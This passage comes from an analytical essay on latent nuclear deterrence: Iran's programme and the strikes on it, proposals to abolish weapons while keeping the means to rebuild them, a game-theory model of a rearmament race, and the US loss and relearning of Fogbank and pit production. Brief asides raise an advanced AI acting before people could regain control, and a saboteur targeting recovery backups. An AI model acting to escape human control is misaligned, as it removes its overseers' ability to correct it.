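Brewer takes this condition to mean that the programme must not be "unambiguously" intended to produce weapons. On that reading, Iran met the condition, because American and Israeli intelligence agencies both believed Khamenei had not given the order to build a bomb. Even Netanyahu, defending the June 2025 attack, said Iran might have been a few months to a year away from having one.

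Fuhrmann put the condition differently in August 2026, saying that a state must be able to reassure others that it is "not bent on arming". This is much harder to satisfy because it depends on what a rival believes, and a rival may not care that the leader has not signed the order yet.

Both readings have some basis in Fuhrmann's work. His statistics classify programmes by what their owners have decided, so Iran's counts as restrained and should have coincided with better relations with its rivals. His theory, however, concerns what rivals think. Iran's rivals did not see its programme as restrained, so the case is stronger evidence against his classification than against his theory.

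There were signs before the attack that Iran had failed to reassure its rivals. This matters because no evidence could count against the theory if an attack were the only sign of such a failure. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places, and inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In April 2024 Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, when a diversion of nuclear material would have been most alarming. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement over undeclared material and sites, and that the agency could not rule out a diversion.

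Iran showed some restraint by remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in early 2024, slightly reducing its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of this uranium. But counting uranium could not reassure anyone about computer models and explosives research, which Iran hid and its enemies found anyway.

The secret work also undercut the threats. Iranian scientists were already working on the parts that would take longest once Iran decided to build a bomb, so Israel had little reason to believe that Iran would refrain from building one if left alone. Iran therefore probably failed the condition as Fuhrmann now states it. Volpe's view that a state can come too close to a bomb fits Iran much better than Japan.

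### The window of vulnerability

A capacity that is nearly usable gives an opponent a reason to strike before it is ready. Scholars call the period when a state is exposed to such a strike the *window of vulnerability*. It opens when rivals begin to expect a bomb and closes when the state has a usable weapon, because attacking then becomes far more dangerous.

A made-up example shows how the window can open. Suppose a rival puts the harm from an Iranian bomb at 100 units and sees a 10 percent chance that Iran will build one if nobody intervenes. It expects a strike to remove 80 percent of that risk. The strike would prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 100, or 8, units of expected harm. If Iranian retaliation would do 25 units of harm to the rival, it does not strike.

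Now suppose Iran moves closer to a bomb, and the rival raises its estimate of the chance of a bomb from 10 to 40 percent. Iran has also put more of its plants underground, so a strike would remove only half of the risk. The strike is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 100, or 20, which is still less than the expected harm from retaliation, 25. Then Iran loses most of its missiles and allies, the expected harm from retaliation falls to 10, and the rival attacks. If the rival had still put the chance of a bomb at 10 percent, the strike would have been worth only 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5, and the rival would not have attacked even a weakened Iran.

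Once Iran had the uranium, it would still have needed months to assemble a deliverable weapon, and it had no safe way to get through those months. It would have had to hide the work or protect it from bombing the whole time. Israel had excellent intelligence inside Iran, and in July 2024 it had killed the political leader of Hamas with a bomb hidden in his bedroom in Tehran. Secret research in advance could shorten the final stage, but it would also bring the attack sooner if Israel discovered it. Some writers fear a similar period of vulnerability with advanced AI, which might act before people could take back control.

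### Other explanations, and the limits of one case

The main alternative to the nuclear explanation is that Iran's other forces were weak. Before October 2023, an Israeli attack on the nuclear programme risked retaliation by thousands of Hezbollah rockets and a large missile attack from Iran itself. By the end of 2024, that risk was much smaller. Brewer combines the two explanations. He thinks latent deterrence failed because Iran was weak in conventional arms while its nuclear programme was advanced enough to worry its enemies and exposed enough to tempt them to attack.

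Israel also became more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack, and Trump, unlike Biden, saw force as a complement to nuclear diplomacy. Israel may also have doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and Brewer thinks this doubt was apparently justified. Since these changes all came within about two years, no one can tell from this case alone how much each contributed.

The link between capability and insecurity also doesn't prove much about cause. Iran's nuclear capability grew through most of the period, so it would have correlated with anything else that was getting worse. The link did not hold after June 2025, when Iran's enrichment plants were in ruins. Israel and the United States attacked again eight months later, on a larger scale, which would be hard to explain if losing its capability had made Iran safer. Brewer attributes that attack partly to Iran's weakness, along with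 widespread protests in the country and fears that it was rebuilding its forces.

This single case shows that being within weeks of having the material for a bomb, and saying so, is not enough to prevent an attack on the plants that make that material. It cannot show that latent deterrence always fails, or that Iran would have been safer without a nuclear programme. It is also weak evidence about a country such as Japan, which has a powerful ally and has not threatened to build a bomb.

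### The programme at the end of 2026

The attacks greatly reduced Iran's equipment, but outsiders now know less about what remains. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but had no access to the enrichment plants.

Inspectors are also worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that they have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and they were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where the agency believes Iran stores its most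 highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency may fear Iran is moving some of that uranium towards the new plant.

In June, American officials presented a memorandum with Iran as a first step towards a settlement. According to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), it called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, but not a permanent end to them. The Arms Control Association's December account credits the memorandum with ending the war, but its November account, *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026), still describes the war as ongoing. In October both sides were threatening to escalate. Trump has also threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear site.

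The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran's security chief ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. A day later Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

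## Abolishing nuclear weapons while keeping the means to rebuild them

When Iran tried to deter an attack with a bomb it had not built, the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly had some. Some strategists have proposed that every state give up its nuclear weapons, so that none would have that advantage, but that the major powers keep the materials, factories and experts to build them again. If one state cheated, the others would rearm, so cheating would gain it little.

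### Factories that deter factories

Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons while keeping the means to rebuild them to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. The report therefore proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs and no country would fall behind.

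The American writer Jonathan Schell developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Earlier disarmament plans had seemed to need a world government to enforce them, and hardly any state wanted one. Schell's alternative relied on the fact that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so any nation that broke the agreement would face "a similar nuclear buildup by the threatened nations". The treaty would let states prepare to make nuclear weapons and would regulate how ready they could be. Schell called this *weaponless deterrence*, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He insisted that the capacity to rearm must be able to survive an attack by whoever rearmed first. He also wanted missile defences, which might stop the small, untested force that a cheating state could build in secret.

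A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Schell wanted to freeze the political status quo without saying whose status quo it was or who would preserve it.

In 1997 the defence analyst Michael Mazarr edited a book on what he called *virtual nuclear arsenals*. States would take their weapons apart but keep the missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, and they could put a few dozen weapons back together within days or weeks. This would be faster than under Schell's proposal because states would mostly have to reassemble weapons rather than manufacture them.

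Both versions are meant to win over people who distrust disarmament. Acton (2016) observes that the case for virtual abolition draws on the same self-help arguments that realists usually make against giving up the bomb. American governments have accepted part of this reasoning. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, the United States planned to keep fewer spare warheads and rely more on its ability to make new ones, though relearning how to make some parts has taken many years.

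### Schelling's "nervous world"

Thomas Schelling thought that advocates of abolition had never examined what would happen if a major war broke out. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) starts with what it means to "have the bomb". He compares this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answers "not really", but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A country's nuclear capacity is therefore best described as a schedule of how many weapons it could have by what date, which a treaty could lengthen but not abolish.

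No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended. Schelling argued that at the start of another war on that scale, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and so would begin rearming itself. He expected governments to have hidden bomb material in advance. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, and he thought only a whistle-blower was likely to reveal it.

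The first government to get a bomb might use it on its enemies' rebuilding sites and demand surrender while it built more. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless its enemies let its inspectors or saboteurs search for their scientists, laboratories and plutonium. Or it might try to kill its enemies' leaders. Schelling notes that each of these actions would be "in the interest of self-defense". He allows for one better outcome, a crash "rearmament agreement" in which all sides would build small arsenals under the same inspectors who had policed disarmament.

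Schelling expected governments to prepare for this in peacetime. The United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen others would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack, hold practice drills, and maintain secure emergency communications. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, and whoever got the first few weapons would use them to coerce or pre-empt.

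Schelling had been making versions of this argument since the early 1960s. "Short of universal brain surgery", he wrote in a 1962 essay on deterrence under total disarmament, people will remember how to build weapons. *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (2016), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, reprints the passage. He concluded that disarmament, like arms control, depends on mutual deterrence, and makes war less likely only if it reduces the incentives to start one.

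Schelling's model of failure was the summer of 1914. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces long extracts from his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which describes how railways and army reserves made mobilization fast but very hard to stop. An enemy also could not tell preparing for war from launching one. If neither side had nuclear weapons, he thought, a difference in how fast they could rearm might be decisive. Nuclear facilities would become the overriding target, "like the king in chess", and an attacker could destroy them with ordinary explosives or commandos, much as Israel and the United States later bombed Iran's plants.

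Kenneth Waltz worried more that a reserve would fail to deter rivals than that it would provoke them. He wrote in Mazarr's book that "Factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods", and argued that only the finished weapons could. An aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before anyone had rearmed, then count on its victims being reluctant to fight a nuclear war to recover it. Allies who doubted American promises when the United States had thousands of warheads would hardly trust a promise to build some. Like Schelling, Waltz feared that virtual arsenals would bring back the temptation to move first, which weapons able to survive a first strike had removed.

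Ford's further objection, which has had little attention, is that the threat to rearm deters a state only if it wants the bomb in order to gain an advantage over disarmed rivals. A weak country that fears its neighbour's tanks might prefer that both have nuclear weapons rather than neither.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pointed out in 1960 that cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. Twenty hidden bombs would add 2 percent to an arsenal of a thousand, but would give their owner a monopoly in a disarmed world.

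### Two states in a race

A simple model shows when Schelling's race would start. Suppose two disarmed states each need R months to build a first bomb, and each takes d months to notice that the other has begun. State A begins in month 0 and has its bomb in month R. State B notices in month d, begins at once, and has its bomb in month d + R. A's head start is

(d + R) − R = d.

Suppose states A and B each need six months to rebuild a bomb, and B starts when it notices that A has started. If B notices after one month, A has a bomb in month 6 and B in month 7. If B takes four months to notice, it has no bomb until month 10. A's head start is the time B takes to notice, whether rebuilding takes six months or a year, provided that B notices before A finishes. If B learns nothing until A announces its bomb, the head start is the full rebuilding time.

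Whether A begins at all depends on what the head start is worth and on what it expects B to do. Give each state a made-up score of 10 if both hold back and 4 if both begin together, since a race is expensive and dangerous. If only one begins, it gets 2 points more than 4 for every month of its head start, and the other gets 2 points less. A state that "waits" begins only after it notices the other's work. With d at one month, the scores are:

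| | B waits | B begins |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 6 |
| **A begins** | A 6, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting too, scoring 10 points instead of 6. If A expects B to begin, A does better by beginning, scoring 4 instead of 2. The same is true for B. Restraint is therefore stable as long as each side expects the other to wait, and a race is stable as long as each expects the other to begin. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

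A does not need to be certain of B. If p is the probability that B waits, A should wait when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 6p + 4(1 − p),

which means p must be above one third. For other detection times p must be above d/3. With a two-month delay, A has to think B's restraint more than two thirds likely. With a four-month delay, moving first is worth 12 points, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, and A begins even if it is sure that B would have waited.

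This makes Schelling's worry about war more precise. Two states at peace might each be 90 percent confident in the other's restraint, which would make a detection delay of up to 2.7 months safe. If a war cuts that confidence to 30 percent, the longest safe delay drops to 0.9 months, even if their factories and inspections stay the same. A 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asks how nations could ever become confident that their rivals would fight and lose a major war without rebuilding the bomb.

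Restraint is harder to sustain when more states are involved. If a government thinks each of its nine rivals is 95 percent likely to hold back from rearming, independently of the others, it should put the chance that all nine do so at about 63 percent. The strategist Brad Roberts feared "wildfire" proliferation for a related reason, since each country that prepared to rearm would give its neighbours a reason to do the same.

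Rivals can make the race less attractive without trusting each other. In a 1960 essay reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), Schelling wrote that the Americans and the Soviets had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage made war more likely even when both sides had it. The equivalent in the table would be an agreement that lowered the 6 points for beginning first.

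### Replies to Schelling

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a direct reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) argues that Schelling exaggerates what a few bombs can do. He says nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that this has not won wars. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, and the Confederacy kept fighting until its armies were surrounded. He argues that powers that had agreed to disarm would already have accepted that destroying cities does not win wars. They would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation, and a government would weigh the consequences before it rearmed.

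In the model, this argument makes each month of head start worth less. If a month is worth 1 point rather than 2, a two-month delay requires confidence of only one third instead of two thirds. But the argument also weakens Schell's scheme. If a handful of bombs can't win a war, a country that cheats has little to fear from others building a handful. Japan's surrender days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is the obvious counter-example to the claim that a few bombs can't win a war, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

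Other replies concern detection. Bollfrass thinks only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. A state would also need more than plutonium in a freezer to rearm. It would guard its bomb material heavily, if only to keep it from thieves and terrorists, and inspectors can look for guards and fences. It would need specialists who practised the work, and their movements, purchases and workplaces would leave traces. Before giving up their last weapons, states would presumably have granted inspectors much wider powers than they have now, including the power to follow up such traces.

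This argument is persuasive for a programme large enough to build an arsenal quickly, but less so for a few finished bombs, which need little practice and few people.

Detecting a violation also does no good until a government acts on it. According to Ford, the weapons inspector David Kay warned that leaders tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force an unpleasant choice, as when Allied inspectors ignored Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars. In a disarmed world, the choice would be whether to restart the nuclear arms race. If inspectors notice A's work after one month and B's cabinet argues about it for three more, d is four months, and by the scores above restraint has already failed.

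Schelling's critics also say that he imagined a world without nuclear weapons but otherwise the same as today's. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, credit the political scientist Harald Müller with this criticism. They argue that states would disarm in many small steps, and only while relations, institutions and inspections improved. By the time they reached zero, each state would have far better reasons to expect restraint from the others.

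That may well be true on the day the last weapon is dismantled, but the reserve exists for the years afterwards. Reppy and Kelleher began their project in early 2014 and reported three years later that Russia's annexation of Crimea, North Korean tests and other events had worsened the outlook for disarmament. They came to look for arrangements that could absorb shocks, because they no longer thought shocks could be avoided.

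Mazarr replied that states racing to rebuild would be unlikely to plan to fire each weapon as they finished it. Ford asks why a government about to lose a war would keep to a doctrine of holding fire, and Mazarr doesn't seem to have a good answer.

Some supporters of abolition wanted countries to keep the means to rebuild only temporarily. Müller would accept virtual arsenals only as a stage on the way to "a more genuine zero", because the people who kept them would have an interest in preventing their final abolition. In *The Power of Abolition* (2009), Schell wrote that disarmament should continue with steps "below zero" after the last weapon was gone. He still thought that if Russia broke the agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

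### Speed, visibility, survivability and symmetry

The two sides disagree about whether a disarmed world would be stable, but they largely agree that its stability would depend on how fast states could rearm, whether others would see them doing it, whether the capacity to rearm would survive an attack, and how evenly that capacity was spread among states. These four variables can describe any capacity held in reserve.

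The ability to rebuild quickly helps the state that has it but worries its rivals. Rebuilding time doesn't change the length of a head start, but it determines how long others have to respond before the first bomb exists. That time is R − d months, where R is the rebuilding time and d is the time states take to notice each other's work. If d is one month, diplomats have eleven months when rebuilding takes a year, but only one when it takes two months. Slow factories also produce fewer bombs during a head start, so states gain less by rushing. The drawback of slow rebuilding is Waltz's Hamburg problem, in which an aggressor can finish a short war before anyone has rearmed. Mazarr's disassembled weapons would deter such an attack better than Schell's factories, but they would leave less time to stop a race. An ordinary fallback doesn't involve this trade-off because it threatens nobody.

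Visibility shortens d, which is the most direct way to make restraint safe, but it also helps an attacker find targets. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and that the conflict might be impossible to resolve. Crews who have not handled a weapon for decades will make mistakes unless they drill, but a drill during a crisis may look like the start of rearmament. Drills for an ordinary fallback from AI alarm nobody, but a saboteur may still learn from a published recovery plan which backup to destroy first.

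A reserve capacity survives only if every necessary part of it does. An enemy has to find a submarine at sea to destroy the missile threat it poses. But an enemy could stop a disarmed state from rearming, Ford points out, by attacking the warhead store, the assembly plant, the missiles, the port or the communications between them. If there are five such links and each has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A second, separate set would raise the chance of having one complete set to about 83 percent. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed burying the facilities in deep tunnels, but Ford doubts that this would help much if the tunnels protected the parts and not the connections between them. The same calculation applies to a bank that wants its staff to resume screening payments, since it also needs every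 part at once.

How quickly each state can rebuild may matter more than which one starts first. Suppose state A needs three months to build a bomb, state B needs eight, and each detects the other's work after one month. A will have a bomb six months before B if A starts first, and four months before B even if B starts first. B can get a bomb first only by hiding its work for more than five months or by wrecking A's plants, so the slower state has the stronger motive to cheat or attack early. Mazarr called such differences in reaction time "perhaps the most serious challenge" for virtual arsenals.

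A treaty could in principle require every state to be equally slow to rebuild its weapons. Ford can hardly imagine how, given that states differ in their warhead designs, factories, military procedures and safety laws. Russia can probably make far more plutonium warhead cores per year than the United States, and Mazarr suspected that dictatorships would be quicker than democracies to decide to rearm. States might also compete to shorten the time they need to rebuild.

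Outside the military, symmetry matters when one party can exploit another's slow recovery. For example, an AI supplier may be able to withdraw a service in a day, while its customer needs six months to replace it.

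## How the United States lost and relearned how to make warhead parts

Plans to abolish nuclear weapons but keep the means to rebuild them assume that a country that has made warheads can make them again. The United States never gave up its arsenal, but it has tested this assumption with parts of its warheads. Around 1990, it stopped making a secret material code-named Fogbank and closed the plant that mass-produced *pits*, the warheads' plutonium cores. It later needed to make both again. Restoring Fogbank production took about eight years, and the country still does not make pits at scale.

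### The restart of Fogbank

The US government does not say what Fogbank is or does. Outside experts believe it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. They think it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb and helps the first explosion set off the second. In the 1980s, workers at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee made it for the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

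In the early 1990s the government ended production and later dismantled the factory, leaving only a small pilot plant. Nobody was planning to refurbish the W76 at the time. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and then chose to keep its old warheads in service because it could not test new designs. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life, which required more Fogbank.

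The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan. It would open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and develop an easier substitute.

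All three parts went wrong. The factory was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and argued with the NNSA over which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction.

The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other weapons. Work resumed in 2004. The staff did less work than planned, but they learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality.

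The NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had worked in nuclear tests. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against the reasoning "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but the effort failed. The agency missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead and went back to developing a substitute.

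### The missing impurity

The War Zone, citing a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. The new material was purer than the original, but the warhead needed the old impurity to work as intended. Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, adds that modern cleaning methods had removed the substance that caused the impurity. This is a weaker source, but the detail fits the Los Alamos account. Once the engineers understood the problem, they changed the process to make the material less pure.

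The original engineers apparently never knew that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told the NNSA about it after they retired. As long as workers cleaned the ingredients in the old way, they made good Fogbank without knowing why. Fuller records might have described the old cleaning method, but an engineer reading them would have had no reason to choose it over one that cleaned better.

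### One year, eight years or ten

Published accounts of the delay range from one year to ten because they measure different things. The GAO counts one year, the delay in the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The War Zone counts from the decision in 2000 to restart production until success in 2008. Historic Mysteries gives ten years, apparently rounding up the time until the Navy received the warheads in 2009.

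The best estimate is that the recovery took eight years. The one-year figure is how far it ran past schedule. The Navy could wait because it still had the old warheads, though it had to replace ageing parts in them.

The usual cost figure of $69 million covers the failed restart and the delay but not the new factory, so it understates the full cost of recovering Fogbank. According to the GAO, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby. The standby cost included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

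### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

Five years before the NNSA decided to restart Fogbank, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that even the ability to design nuclear weapons could fade. They drew on the history of how the weapons developed and spread, and on designers' recollections.

Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes from them. *Explicit knowledge* is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents. *Tacit knowledge* is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot pass it on through documents alone. A baker can write down a recipe but may struggle to describe how the dough should feel.

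If designing a weapon requires tacit knowledge, each generation of designers has to learn it from the one before. If design work stops and the last designers die without successors, that knowledge dies with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons would then have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A later team would have to reinvent much of what it could not copy. The Independent's account of their argument predicts that such a team would fail at first and learn slowly, since even experienced scientists sometimes need face-to-face instruction or long trial and error.

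Jonathan Schell's plan for abolition relied on the opposite idea, that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. The two ideas can both be true, because the physics could survive in libraries while the skill of applying it disappeared. A rearmament race would then start more slowly than Schell expected. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss of skill as a goal. He argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and letting tacit knowledge erode. Anyone who wants to keep a fallback has to protect the same things.

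The Fogbank case only partly supports the argument. It concerns manufacturing rather than design, and the NNSA eventually succeeded with few of the original staff. No expert had known the crucial detail, so it was also not tacit knowledge in the usual sense.

The NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says it had to rebuild its production capacity from nothing, and that the departure of experienced staff made this harder. The GAO says the knowledge was lost. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since an agency can have a recipe and still be unable to make the product.

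### Pits: an archive without a workforce

Better records survived for pits. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits now in American warheads. It made them from 1952 until 1989, when it shut down after a raid by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings that the plant left behind in a Denver vault. Los Alamos copied some of them around 2000 and began moving the whole archive in 2019. By mid-2020, Los Alamos staff could quickly retrieve about a quarter of the technical reports electronically.

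The archive has already saved money. The NNSA was planning $2.5 million in experiments when former Rocky Flats employees remembered that the plant had already done them. Within 20 minutes, staff found 29 useful documents in the archive. But the saving depended on people who knew what to look for, and they will retire too. Bob Putnam, who once ran pit manufacturing at Los Alamos, compared working from the archive to recreating the Sistine Chapel from drawings.

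Los Alamos made 31 pits between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*. The law now requires the NNSA to be able to make at least 80 a year by 2030. The agency plans to make 30 of them at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but officials told Congress in 2022 that they would miss the 2030 date.

The number of pits Los Alamos now makes is not public. The law required at least 10 in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026, but in October 2025 the NNSA would not tell The Washington Times whether it had met the requirement. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, testified that the laboratory had "just begun" production, as Salem (2026) reports in *EnergySec*. Two months earlier, an NNSA memo had set an objective of 60 pits a year there by the end of 2028, twice the planned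 rate. The site's equipment is already late, and the GAO attributed the delays partly to trouble obtaining gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

### The price of the Savannah River plant

When the NNSA approved the conceptual design of the Savannah River plant, it estimated that the plant would cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion and be complete between 2032 and 2035 (Department of Energy, *NNSA approves Critical Decision 1 for Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility*). In February 2026 the GAO reported a cost of more than $22 billion and completion in September 2035 (Liang, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, 2026). The NNSA used $25 billion in its next budget request, calling the figure a "budgetary placeholder". In October it set a formal baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for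 SRPPF main building*, 2026).

Even the formal baseline may change. The department's rules normally require a design to be 90 percent mature before the NNSA sets a baseline, but a revised plan for this project allows 60 percent, according to a passage from the GAO's 2026 report quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch (2026). The GAO also found that NNSA employees doubted the completion date and that the contractor had delivered designs late and with inadequacies.

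There is no official total cost for the whole effort. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), the GAO found at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for making 80 pits a year at both sites. The main building at Savannah River alone now has a budget near the top of that range. As of April 2026, the NNSA still had no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost that met the GAO's standards, though it hoped to have one in December.

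The agency's other projects are also late and over budget. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* reports that overruns on major projects already under way rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and their combined delays grew from 9 years to 30. Two uranium buildings at Y-12 accounted for 80 percent of the overruns. The GAO blamed management, suppliers and input prices.

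### Bad management or lost expertise

Arms-control analysts have long objected to treating these episodes as proof of lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) that poor planning and incompetent management contributed at least as much to the trouble as a missing workforce or old factories. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and says that restarting Fogbank required only putting some emphasis on it.

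Each side had a reason to favor its own explanation. In 2007 the NNSA wanted money for a new warhead that would avoid an expensive "specialty" material, widely believed to be Fogbank, and a story about lost knowledge helped its case. Lewis (2008), an arms-control specialist, complained that officials talked freely about Fogbank when doing so might bring in funds and said little afterwards. Disarmament groups did not want the episode used to justify new weapons and factories.

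The dates support the critics on the missed deadline. The NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process. The factory opened around spring 2006, and the agency was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, so the estimate was about right. The GAO noted that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. If the factory had opened on time, the first warhead might have been on time too. But the agency still had to spend two years relearning the process because production had stopped.

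Managing construction is also a skill that lapses, so the management and expertise explanations partly overlap. The Fogbank factory was the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, and the GAO thought this lack of recent experience made problems more likely. Responding to the GAO's 2026 findings, congressional staff told ENR, a construction trade publication, that the NNSA lacked the expertise to judge the scope of such large projects. But the agency has had plenty of recent practice and its schedules are still unrealistic, which points to management as the problem.

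### How long the old pits will last

Critics also say there is no need to hurry. A study completed in March 2026 by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, found the pits "aging slowly", with no changes that cast doubt on how the weapons would perform now. In 2006 the group had put the minimum lifetime of most types above 100 years. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accuses the NNSA of cutting safety corners and bypassing financial oversight to fix a problem that scientists say does not exist.

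JASON's findings weaken the case for haste, but the group also encouraged the NNSA to keep establishing a production capability in case ageing causes trouble later. Replacing a stockpile takes a long time. Suppose 3,200 pits need replacing by 2080. At 80 a year the work would take 40 years, so the factories would have to reach full output by 2040. A few years' delay at Savannah River would do no harm, but waiting until the pits began to fail would be too late. Besides guarding against ageing, the programme is meant to supply new pits for a warhead called the W87-1.

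### Recovery time when only the documents survive

Getting a Fogbank factory open took about six of the eight years, and relearning the process took the other two. The records gave staff a starting point but didn't show which details mattered, so staff learned that by making bad batches. The two-year figure comes from one unusual material, so it can't be used to predict how long relearning takes elsewhere. But it shows that an organisation with good documents and no practice should allow time for trial and error when estimating its recovery time.

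Some of that relearning can overlap with construction if people have something to practise on. If the NNSA had done half of its relearning in the pilot plant, and the lessons had carried over, it would have had usable Fogbank around spring 2007, before the deadline. The agency is now trying this with pits by building a training centre at Savannah River, where operators will practise with substitute materials on the same kinds of equipment as in the main building. The centre is expected to cost $1.4 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Full production approved for Savannah River pit production training center* (2026).

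A bank could run into the same problem when rebuilding an old rules engine for screening payments. The manual may list every rule but leave out that a clerk used to correct the dates in one data feed by hand. Engineers would discover the omission only when they ran the rebuilt engine on real payments and it missed things the old one had caught.

Old stock has given the United States time to recover. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NNSA approved Y-12 to resume making "binary" alloy, a material for warhead casings, after 20 years of using up an old supply. When the agency could no longer make a plastic for the B61 bomb and failed to produce a substitute, it took the original material out of retired bombs. This worked only because the military dropped a requirement and cut the number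 of bombs to refurbish by about two thirds. Services cannot be stockpiled in this way. A bank, for example, cannot screen next month's payments in advance, so if it loses the ability to screen them, it has to recover within days.

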